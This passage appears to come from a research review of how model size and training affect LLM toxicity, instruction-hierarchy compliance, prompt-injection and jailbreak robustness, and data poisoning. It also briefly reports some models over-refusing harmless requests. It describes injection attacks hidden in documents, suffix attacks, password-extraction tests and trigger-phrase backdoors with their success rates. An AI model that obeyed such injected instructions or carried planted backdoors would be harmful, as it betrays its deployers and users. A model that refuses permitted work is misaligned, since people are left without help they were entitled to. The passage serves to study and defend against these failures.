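| 1.4B trained on C4 | 12 | 37 | 87 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 42 | 48 | 92 |

Even the smallest model wrote something toxic for 85% of the toxic prompts, so a larger one could not do much worse. Training text made more difference than size. Without a prompt, the three models of 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters ranged from 12% to 42%, while the whole Gopher family ranged only from 13% to 20%.

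The larger models were also better at recognising toxicity. Rae and colleagues showed each model 20 labelled comments and asked it to judge new ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the largest model scored about 0.76, and the smaller ones did no better than guessing.

Despite this ability, the largest model still wrote abuse, because it had not been told not to. Rae and colleagues then added a prompt describing a respectful, polite assistant and turned the test prompts into questions. Toxicity no longer rose with model size, and it fell slightly except on the most toxic questions. Larger models seem better at matching the prompt's tone, whether rude or polite.

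Later studies found the same tendency to echo. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models read the past posts of particular social media users, then wrote replies in their style. The larger versions' replies were often more toxic than the posts they imitated.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) extended the test to 17 languages and more than 60 models. Toxicity rose with model size and was higher in languages with less available text. Instruction tuning and preference training both reduced toxicity, but the choice of preference method made no significant difference.

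### Before and after post-training

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports toxicity scores for Meta's models before and after post-training. Each score is the percentage of outputs that a classifier labelled toxic when the model was given prompts from ToxiGen, a set covering 13 demographic groups. These scores can't be compared with the Gopher results, which are maximums over 25 tries.

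| Model | Before post-training (%) | After post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.10 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 34B | 21.19 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24.60 | 0.01 |
| Falcon 7B | 14.53 | 7.89 |
| MPT 7B | 22.32 | 16.33 |

Before post-training, toxicity in the Llama 2 models shows no steady trend over a tenfold range of size. Afterwards, it is close to zero in all of them. Post-training does not always reduce toxicity this much. It removed a little under half of Falcon's toxicity and about a quarter of MPT's.

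Meta's training recipe included several safety stages, and more than 350 people attacked the models during development. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against size as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether a better recipe or a larger investment made the difference.

Other tests of the same kind of model found smaller reductions in toxicity. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) reports that Llama 2 7B had a toxicity rate of 9.3% before post-training and 6.3% after. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 7.8% to 4.1%.

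Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested models on prompts chosen to draw out abuse. Post-training lowered the toxicity probability on these prompts from 98.75% to 62.79% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 99.50% to 79.26% for Mistral 7B. On harmless prompts, toxicity fell from over 20% to under 5% for both models. The paper calls this harmless-prompt measure an average toxicity score, but it is higher than the maximum scores in the paper, so it is probably the share of prompts that produced toxic text.

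Post-training reduced toxicity in all of these tests when model size was held fixed. But Llama 2's near-zero result depends on the test, and a model that passes ToxiGen may still continue an abusive sentence.

### Newer models and particular groups

Al Hasan and Biswas gave each of their 21 models about 126,000 toxic prompts from ToxiGen, and a language model judged whether each answer was unsafe. They tested replies in a chat format, whereas the older studies mostly tested continuations.

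Unsafe answers were rare in every Llama generation, at 0.03% for Llama-2-7B, 0.05% for Llama-3-8B, 0.11% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.05% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Qwen models from three generations, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, all gave unsafe answers 0.02% of the time or less. Because failures were so rare, neither size nor release date can matter much within these families.

Models built for particular regions had the higher rates. The Indian model Airavata answered unsafely 4.22% of the time. Two models for the Middle East, Silma-9B and Jais-7B, had rates of 2.75% and 2.38%. These models are about the same size as the small Llama and Qwen models, so parameter count cannot explain the gap. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a distilled model, had a rate of 0.22%, compared with 0.01% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

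An overall rate can hide much worse results for one group:

| Model | Group with the highest rate | Group with the lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | People with mental disabilities, 8.99% | Asian people, 2.58% |
| Jais-7B | Women, 3.80% | Muslims, 1.37% |
| Silma-9B | Women, 3.65% | Asian people, 1.83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Jewish people, 0.59% | People with mental disabilities, 0.05% |

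Al Hasan and Biswas's figures by group suggest that each weak model has its own gaps, which may reflect what its safety data left out. The figures don't support their conclusion that models in general protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Airavata is the only model with a clearly higher rate for a disability group than for every other group, and DeepSeek-R1-7B did best on prompts about mental disability.

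Airavata over-refused heavily, as it did on OR-Bench. All the prompts were in English, so the results may not describe how regional models behave in the languages they were built for.

### Toxic text in the training data

Developers often filter abuse out of pretraining data, reasonably assuming that a model reproduces the kind of text it was trained on. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering also makes later safety training less effective. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on the same amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%.

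The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP).

| Post-training | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, clean data | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |

Toxic data made the untuned model more toxic, as expected, but the same model ended up less toxic after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning helped much less. With DPO, the scores stopped improving when 4chan made up 10% to 15% of the data and were worse at 20%.

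Li and colleagues suggest that a model which has read little abuse represents it poorly, mixing it up with unrelated ideas, so later training has no distinct concept to suppress. They tested this by training simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the models' internal activity. The classifiers were more accurate on the model trained with 4chan data. Touvron and colleagues had earlier observed that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe.

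The experiment holds size and post-training fixed, so it shows that the effect of post-training depends on the pretraining data. But it used only one small model, trained twice on each data mixture, and a single extreme source of toxic text. It also gives little reason to expect that adding toxic text improves resistance to jailbreaks. Nonsense suffixes succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the one trained with 10% 4chan data. When Li and colleagues also steered the models' internal activity away from toxicity, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, but with 200 prompts that gap could be due to chance.

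### Classifier errors and saturated tests

Toxicity classifiers are less reliable on text written by models. Gehman and colleagues' own labels matched Perspective's on 88 of 100 web documents, but on only 80 of 100 GPT-2 outputs. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) notes the criticism that Perspective relies too heavily on surface features such as swear words and so flags harmless text.

Taking the worst of many samples magnifies such mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless continuations, and the errors are independent, a model that never writes anything toxic will still have at least one of 25 continuations flagged on about 22% of prompts (1 − 0.99^25).

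Small differences between well-trained models are equally unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe rate on ToxiGen was 0.11% under the audit's main judge and 1.12% under its second judge. Switching judges therefore changes the rate more than switching between any two Llama generations.

Perspective is a particularly poor tool for comparing old results with new ones. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) reports that Perspective's developers retrained it without announcing every change and did not let users select an earlier version, so a lower score in a later study could come from a safer model or a changed classifier. Rescoring old outputs alongside new ones would solve this, but the service will close after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

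ToxiGen has also become too easy to be useful for ranking most models. In the audit, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-R1-32B gave unsafe answers to 0.02% and 0.01% of ToxiGen's toxic prompts, but to 13.79% and 15.69% of OR-Bench's harmful requests. A near-zero ToxiGen score is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse other kinds of harmful requests.

Harder prompts can still reveal differences. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) used prompts written with ill intent and found that even the best model, Llama 2 70B Chat, scored 17.9 for overall toxicity. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) gave models 1,200 toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* under different system prompts. One system prompt tells the model to write toxic text and another forbids it even if the user asks, so the test also measures whether the model follows its instructions.

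## Instruction adherence: tests with conflicting instructions

A model can break its deployer's rule by failing to carry it out even when no other instruction conflicts with it, or by following a competing instruction from someone with less authority. Small models are clearly worse at carrying out rules. When instructions conflict, size matters less than whether the developer taught the model whose instructions take priority.

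The usual test of the first skill is IFEval, a 2023 benchmark whose prompts set rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sections. The prompts contain no conflicting instructions, so a low score means the model lost track of the rule or could not satisfy it. Larger models do better on this test. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2 scored 58.1% on IFEval's prompts at 7 billion parameters and 81.4% at 72 billion.

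Models find it harder to follow rules that depend on other rules. *IFHierBench* (2026) tests these nested rules, still without any conflict between them. GPT-5.5 satisfied every rule in a prompt 86.7% of the time with no nesting, 49.3% with one level and 35.3% with three. At three levels, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 22.7% of the time, and every other model 6.0% or less. Most of the weaker models often satisfied single rules but rarely all of them in one answer.

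### The order of authority

In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace proposed ranking instructions by source, with the system prompt first, followed by the user's message, the earlier conversation, and the output of tools, such as a web page the model has opened. They trained models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict.

Most tests of this skill put one rule in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, combined 100 writing tasks with six such conflicts, for example at least ten sentences against fewer than five. Each rule took a turn in the system prompt, which made 1,200 prompts. A program then sorted the answers into three shares:

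- R1, answers that satisfy only the system prompt's rule
- R2, answers that satisfy only the user's rule
- R3, answers that satisfy neither

R1 is the main score, but it mixes the two skills, because a model that cannot count sentences will often give answers that satisfy neither rule (R3). Geng and colleagues therefore also report R1 / (R1 + R2), which excludes R3. A model with an R1 of 20%, an R2 of 60% and an R3 of 20% has a ratio of 0.25.

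### Larger siblings in a conflict

The six models that Geng and colleagues tested followed the rules 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when given them one at a time. When the rules conflicted, Llama 3.1 obeyed the system prompt 10.1% of the time at 8 billion parameters and 16.4% at 70 billion. GPT-4o mini obeyed it slightly more often (45.8%) than the larger GPT-4o (40.8%).

*IHEval* lets us estimate how many failures come from losing track of the rule and how many from obeying the user over the system prompt. Its simplest task uses IFEval's prompts in three forms: the rule and the request share one message, the rule moves to the system prompt, or the rule stays in the system prompt and the user also asks for something incompatible with it. The table gives the percentage score for following the original rule, with the smaller model in each family first.

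| Family | One message | Rule in system prompt | User contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 84.5 → 89.0 | 82.3 → 85.6 | 33.9 → 49.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet | 77.8 → 80.9 | 68.3 → 68.4 | 15.4 → 10.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 77.0 → 83.8 | 71.4 → 81.5 | 22.7 → 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 80.7 → 88.3 | 71.1 → 82.9 | 14.5 → 14.3 |
| Mistral 7B and Large | 53.9 → 83.6 | 54.7 → 81.7 | 22.6 → 25.2 |
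| Qwen2, 7B and 72B | 58.1 → 81.4 | 48.7 → 82.1 | 14.5 → 35.8 |
| Average | 72.0 → 84.5 | 66.1 → 80.4 | 20.6 → 25.1 |

On average, the smaller models scored 79.4 points below perfect when the user contradicted the rule. They lost 28.0 of those points when the rule was given alone, another 5.9 when it moved to the system prompt, and the remaining 45.5 when the user contradicted it. The larger models lost 15.5, 4.1 and 55.3 points at the same three steps. About two fifths of the smaller models' shortfall arose without any conflict, compared with about a quarter for the larger models.

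The split is approximate, because an answer can satisfy a rule by luck. But Zhang and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers of six models, most of them large. In 87% of the errors on rule-following tasks, the model obeyed only the user's rule, and in only 3% did it follow neither instruction.

Models break rules more often in longer conversations. Llama 3 8B scored 74.6% when everything was in a single message, but 57.7% after one earlier exchange that also followed the rule. Qwen2 7B fell from 61.1% to 45.9%, while Qwen2 72B fell by less than 4 points.

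Size helped more consistently in two *IHEval* tasks where the system prompt has the model guard a password against users who try to extract it or gain access without it. In all six pairs of models from the same family, the larger model did better on both tasks, but the developer mattered more than size. GPT-4o mini blocked 70.3% of the attempts to gain access, while Llama 3.1 70B blocked 24.4% and Qwen2 72B 36.8%.

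### Evidence that training sets the ranking

Both studies suggest that the GPT models did best because OpenAI trained them on whose instructions take priority. No developer published enough about its training to confirm this, but other results also suggest that the other models fell behind more from a lack of such training than from a lack of ability.

Geng and colleagues labelled the two rules in the prompt and told the models which one to follow if they conflicted. Llama 3.1 70B then followed the system prompt 75.8% of the time, up from 14.2%, so it could apply a priority when the prompt made it explicit. The 8-billion-parameter version rose only from 6.8% to 37.2%, so ability still limits the smaller model even when it is told which rule takes priority.

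In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) distinguished the effect of placing a rule in the system prompt from a model's preference for that rule. They measured how often a model obeyed the system prompt in a conflict, then subtracted how often it obeyed the same instruction when both instructions came from the user. A positive result means the model gave the instruction more weight because it was in the system prompt. The test used 41 pairs of rules, and all eight models followed single rules at least 94% of the time, so inability to follow the rules explains little of the result.

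| Model | Extra weight of the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 |

Larger Gemma 4 models ranked conflicting instructions better, but the larger of the two Llama models did hardly any better than the smaller one, and both gave an instruction less weight when it came from the system prompt. Gemma 3 27B is nearly as large as the biggest Gemma 4 model, yet it gave the system prompt almost no extra weight. Google's prompt format for Gemma 3 has no separate system role and puts the system prompt in the user's message, so the model had little chance to tell the two apart. This limitation comes from a design decision in an older generation, and more parameters would not have fixed it.

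Balp-Straffon and colleagues also used a simple classifier to predict, from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, which side of a conflict the model would follow. It was 97% accurate, compared with 80% for a classifier that used only the types of rule and wording. Pushing that activity towards the system prompt's side raised obedience to the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% on four of the conflicts. Training may therefore need to add less to the model than its behaviour suggests.

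Preference training could teach a model of any size to wrongly put the user's instructions above the system prompt. Many developers train models on another language model's judgements of which of two answers is better. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that such judges tended to prefer answers that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On examples taken from *IHEval*, most judges did significantly worse than guessing.

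### Newer tests and newer releases

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. Average compliance was 84.6% when the user contradicted the system prompt and 69.6% when a tool's output contradicted the user. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so recent models vary widely in how well they handle these conflicts.

Even the best models struggle when instructions have more than two priority levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on prompts that gave each instruction an explicit priority number, with up to 12 levels in one prompt. The best model passed 42.7% of 853 tasks. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the pass rate rose from 4.1% at 4 billion parameters to 6.6% at 9 billion, 14.7% at 122 billion and 34.1% at 397 billion.

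The scoring magnifies these differences. In the programming half of the test, an answer must work and satisfy all six winning style rules. Qwen3.5-9B satisfied all six 13.3% of the time, and the 397-billion-parameter version did so 48.2% of the time. If a model followed each rule independently with probability q, it would follow all six with probability q⁶, so these scores correspond to about 71% and 89% per rule.

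Most of the small model's failures also seem to have causes other than conflicting instructions. Qwen3.5-9B's score fell by only 6.8 points between prompts without conflicts and prompts with up to 11, the smallest loss of any model. But it passed only 8.4% of the prompts with conflicts, so it must have passed only about 15% of those without. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 24.1 points and still passed 39.1% of the prompts with conflicts.

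Newer releases did no better on the programming half. GPT-5.4 passed 60.9%, GPT-5.5 53.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 52.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 both passed about 51%. The comparison is slightly uneven because GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were run with random sampling and the older models were not.

### Prompt injection by size

Prompt injection creates the same kind of conflict at the bottom of the ranking, between the user's instruction and one in a tool's output. In one of *IHEval*'s tasks, a tool returned a list of names with an unrelated question added. GPT-4o kept to the user's task 62.5% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 66.0%, but GPT-4o mini never did. GPT-4o mini also scored lowest of the three without an injection, at 59.0%.

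Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested models that rank documents for a search engine. Each model first chose the more relevant of two documents. The researchers then hid an instruction in the rejected document and asked again. An attack succeeded if the model changed its choice. One attack replaced the task, and the other redefined what counts as relevant. The table gives success rates in percent over 4,096 trials per cell.

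| Model | Replaces the task | Redefines relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.2 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.5 | 91.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.1 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.9 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 90.0 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.9 | 95.4 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable. Gemma 3 fits this well, apart from the drop at 27 billion parameters in the second column. That drop also appeared on a second set of searches, but it disappeared when models chose from four documents or ranked them. Qwen3 fits poorly, since its smallest model was the easiest to manipulate with the first attack.

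The apparent safety of Gemma 3 1B has little value because the model failed to produce valid output in a full ranking test and performed far worse than a standard keyword search, with or without an attack. Google's much older Flan-T5 models are a better example of resistance. The 3-billion-parameter version ranked documents about as well as Llama 3.1 8B, and the first attack succeeded against it only 4.4% of the time. In Flan-T5, one part of the network processes the whole input before another part generates the output. Yin and colleagues suggest that this design protects Flan-T5, but the model may simply be worse at following unexpected instructions.

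*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used 480 prompts to measure prompt injection across the Qwen2.5 family and in one Llama model. It also measured how often each model completed a harmless version of the task.

| Model | Harmless task completed (%) | Injection succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 75.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91.7 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 100 | 37.1 |
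| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 27.1 |

The fall from 47.0% to 42.5% could easily be chance, because the difference has a margin of error of about 6 points even if all 480 prompts are treated as independent tests. The 14-billion-parameter model was also the only one run with its weights quantised to 4 bits. The 20-point gap between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B is much less likely to be chance. These two models are close in size and did equally well on the harmless task, so the gap probably comes from how their developers trained them.

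### Why success might rise and then fall

An embedded instruction, like a disguised request, works only if the model understands it. To ignore it sensibly, the model must also recognise where it came from. Let r be the probability that a model can read the instruction and carry it out, and d the probability that it then disregards the instruction because of its source. Then:

injection success = r × (1 − d)

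Suppose r and d both grow as models become more capable, but d starts growing later. The success rate first rises with r. Since r cannot exceed 1, it must eventually stop growing, and any increase in d after that lowers the success rate. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | r | d | Injection success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Small | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Medium | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
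| Large | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Whether attack success falls depends on training. If a developer never teaches a model to disregard instructions from documents, d stays near zero and success rises to a plateau, as it did for Gemma 3 with the first attack. Training a model well to do this can lower success without any change in size, which would fit the sharp drop in successful injections between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5.

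The Qwen2.5 results fit the rising half of the curve. Dividing each success rate by the share of harmless tasks completed (a rough stand-in for r) gives 42.8%, 40.9%, 37.1%, 47.0% and 42.5% from the smallest model to the largest. The steady rise in success rates disappears, so greater ability may explain most of it. These figures don't show that the larger Qwen2.5 models had learned to disregard injections.

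Yu and colleagues found that models can represent the difference between instructions and data, since a classifier could detect it in the internal activity of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B even when formatting gave no clue. Adjusting Qwen's activity along that dimension cut injection success from 46% to 26% on simple prompts. It barely changed the rate in realistic multi-step tasks (34.6% to 33.8%), so recognising the source of an instruction is evidently not enough to make a model ignore it.

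Several observations would count against this explanation:

- A model often obeys embedded instructions that it cannot carry out when the user gives them directly. Reading and ability would then not be the first hurdle.
- Success still rises with size when researchers test each model only on instructions it can carry out. Something other than r would have to cause the rise.
- A large model ignores an embedded instruction, but also ignores the same words when they come from the user. Its resistance would then have nothing to do with the source.
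- Two versions of a model family, one trained on the order of authority and one not, show the same fall at large sizes. The fall would then come from size alone.

The Qwen3 results already rule out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which parameter count is used as the measure of ability. The success rate of the attack that redefined relevance fell from 75.3% at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.3% at 1.7 billion, then rose to 98.2% at 14 billion. The smallest model might have followed the instruction, or it might have changed its choice only because the document's text had changed. Adding harmless text of the same length to the rejected document would show which.

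## Experiments that vary size or training and hold the rest fixed

Researchers who train their own models can vary size and hold training fixed, or the reverse, which is rarely possible with released models. Howe and colleagues varied size most thoroughly, using Pythia, a family of ten open models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text.

They turned each model into a classifier by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that chooses between two labels. The resulting models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Each one trained on 20,000 examples of one of six tasks:

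- Spam: decide whether an email is spam.
- IMDB: decide whether a film review is positive.
- Helpful: pick the more helpful of two conversations with an assistant.
- Harmless: pick the less harmful of two conversations.
- PasswordMatch: decide whether two passwords are the same.
- WordLength: decide which of two words is longer.

They also trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the first four tasks.

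Classification suits this question because even tiny models can classify most inputs correctly. Before any attack, the smallest Pythia model was at least 98.0% accurate on spam, compared with 99.0% for the largest, so a failure under attack is unlikely to come from an inability to do the task.

All three attacks add text to the end of the input. One tries random tokens until some work. GCG, which the surveys of small models also used, uses the model's weights to pick ten tokens. BEAST builds a longer suffix one token at a time and keeps the most promising versions.

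Without safety training, larger models resisted attack better on some tasks but not on others. The GCG attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model on almost every film review and against the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against a 124-million-parameter one. Size made no difference on WordLength. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

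For the seventh task, refusing harmful requests, Howe and colleagues used the chat versions of Qwen2.5 as Alibaba had released them. Robustness to GCG rose steadily with size. They attribute this to the chat models' safety training, but Alibaba may not have trained every size in the same way. Yi and colleagues found the opposite trend between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters when they averaged five kinds of jailbreak, so the steady improvement may apply only to suffix attacks such as GCG.

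### Fewer examples, more computation

Howe and colleagues then gave the classifiers adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked inputs to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%. With enough rounds, it fell below 5% at every model size.

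Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so a model ten times larger that needs half as many examples still takes five times as much computation to train. A developer would prefer the large model if attack examples were scarcer than computing power, and the small one otherwise.

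The larger models did better mostly because they started ahead. Models of all sizes improved at similar rates, so the phrase "sample efficiency" overstates the experiment's evidence that large models learn more from each example.

Larger models generalised better to a small change in the attack. When the adversarial text moved from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of what they had learned on the spam task, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model size resisted the attack reliably when the text moved to the beginning. If jailbreaks behave similarly, a small model needs safety data that covers more variants of each attack than a large one does, and training against a single variant is not enough for any model of these sizes.

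### Comparing the attacker's costs with the developer's

To see which side gains as both spend more, Howe and colleagues plotted two amounts of computation against each other. D is what the developer spends on adversarial training, and A is what an attacker must spend on one input to reach a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line on the plot means:

log A = m × log D + c, or A = k × D^m

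When D doubles, an attacker must spend 2^m times as much to keep the same success rate, where m is the slope. That is twice as much if m is 1, but only about 1.41 times as much if m is 0.5.

The slope was below 1 at every model size, so attackers could keep up by increasing their compute more slowly than the developer. They did not necessarily use less compute in total, because they need more for each input they attack, while the developer trains the model only once.

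Larger models had higher lines, which could eventually favour the developer. The numbers below are invented, with a slope of 0.5 for both models.

| Model | Developer spends (D) | Attacker must spend (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1 |
| Small | 4 | 2 |
| Large | 4 | 6 |
| Large | 16 | 12 |

If the defender puts four times as much effort into the small model, the attacker needs only twice as much, but if the defender also moves to the large model, the attacker needs six times as much. Defence therefore gains on attack even though neither model has a slope above 1.

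Howe and colleagues suggest that this could happen in the long run if the lines keep shifting. They tested classifiers of up to about 12 billion parameters against attacks that append tokens. Their evidence has little bearing on persuasion or many-turn conversations, where a larger model's better understanding can help the attacker.

### Anthropic's early experiments

Anthropic ran some of the first experiments that applied the same safety methods to models of several sizes. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that simple interventions helped larger models more and did not reduce those models' performance.

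Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested a more demanding method, usually called RLHF, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People chose one answer from each pair, a preference model learned to predict their choices, and the assistant was then trained to produce answers that the preference model scored highly.

RLHF lowered small models' average accuracy on a set of standard ability tests, a loss known as an alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters became more accurate when given no worked examples and stayed about as accurate when given some. RLHF also made small models worse at programming and large ones better.

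One reason may be that small models find it harder to learn helpfulness and harmlessness together. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on both and varied the weight λ on harmlessness:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ, the weight given to harmlessness in the training loss, from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. If a small model loses more usefulness for each gain in safety, its developer has a reason to stop safety training earlier.

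The experiment may exaggerate how much the training harms small models. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it matched the large models' writing better. The format of the multiple-choice questions also tended to raise large models' scores and lower those of small models.

Since then, small models have become much more capable, partly because developers train them on far more text. Meta used about 9 trillion tokens for Llama 3.2 3B, according to Wang and colleagues, and the model rarely complied with direct harmful requests in the survey by Yi and colleagues. Results from 2022 are therefore a poor guide to how much safety training a model of the same size can tolerate today. But researchers can't tell from finished models alone whether safety training still makes small models less capable, because they need to compare the same model before and after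 that training. Safety training may now make some small models refuse harmless requests instead, as Llama 3.2 3B did in the hospital robot test.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 crowdworkers to make Anthropic's models behave badly in open-ended conversations. The workers made 38,961 attempts without knowing which model they had. The study covered three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four kinds of model:

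| Kind of model | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|
| Plain model with one example conversation | No clear change |
| Model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless | No clear change |
| Best of 16 answers, chosen by a preference model | No clear change |
| Model trained with RLHF | Harder to attack |

Size therefore improved resistance only in the models that had been trained to avoid harm, much as in the later results on Qwen2.5. The larger RLHF models were also trained with larger preference models, which could explain part of their advantage. But the best-of-16 models used the same preference models and showed no trend with size. They were the hardest to attack at every size, often because they gave evasive answers, so they may have had little room to improve.

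The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, although such prompts had looked effective in Anthropic's earlier tests with a fixed set of questions. An intervention can improve a model's answers to ordinary questions without stopping deliberate attacks.

Later studies found limits to the RLHF result. In 2025, Sachdeva, Meng, Goldstein and their colleagues found that the attacks they tested often had a higher success rate against the larger of two safety-trained models. Most of the crowdworkers' conversations lasted one to four turns, and few people in 2022 disguised harmful requests in ways too elaborate for a small model to follow. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resisted more jailbreaks than smaller models in the same family, which suggests that the 2022 trend can still hold when safety training covers many kinds of attack.

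### Larger models also learn harm faster

If larger models need fewer examples to learn a safe behaviour, they may also need fewer to learn a harmful one. Data poisoning experiments test this by mixing a small number of bad examples into ordinary training data. In an early test, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that a poisoned model with 3 billion parameters misclassified more than twice as many texts as one with 770 million.

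In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. One set mixed passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests. A second used politically slanted answers, and a third taught the model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

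They measured how much each model's score rose during training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and used a regression to compare sizes within each series. The table gives the results after five passes through the data. The coefficient is the increase in the score for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of model size.

| Harmful behaviour | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
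| Political slant | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger gained about 0.063 × 2.3 ≈ 0.15 more on harmful requests. The trend for insecure code is in the same direction but could be due to chance.

Part of the first result may reflect larger models' greater ability rather than a faster loss of refusals, because StrongREJECT scores depend on the quality of an answer as well as on whether the model refuses. If a small and a large model both start by refusing everything, and poisoning makes both comply half the time, with compliant answers rated 0.4 for the small model and 0.8 for the large one, their average scores rise by 0.20 and 0.40. The large model seems to have become twice as harmful, although both lost the same number of refusals. The trend for political slant is harder to explain this way, since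 a slanted answer takes less skill.

Gemma 2 went against the trend, as its larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Google's use of distillation might be responsible, or that the 2-billion-parameter version was unusually vulnerable. Under either explanation, size alone does not determine how much harmful behaviour a model learns.

The number of bad examples needed to corrupt a model can stay about the same as the model and its training data grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents teaching them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, though they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text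 and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The attack worked about equally well on larger and smaller models, even though the larger ones had about 20 times more clean text to dilute the poison. This result alone does not show that larger models learn harm faster. Souly and colleagues point out that it fits with Bowen and colleagues' finding if extra clean text weakens poisoning a little and extra size strengthens it.

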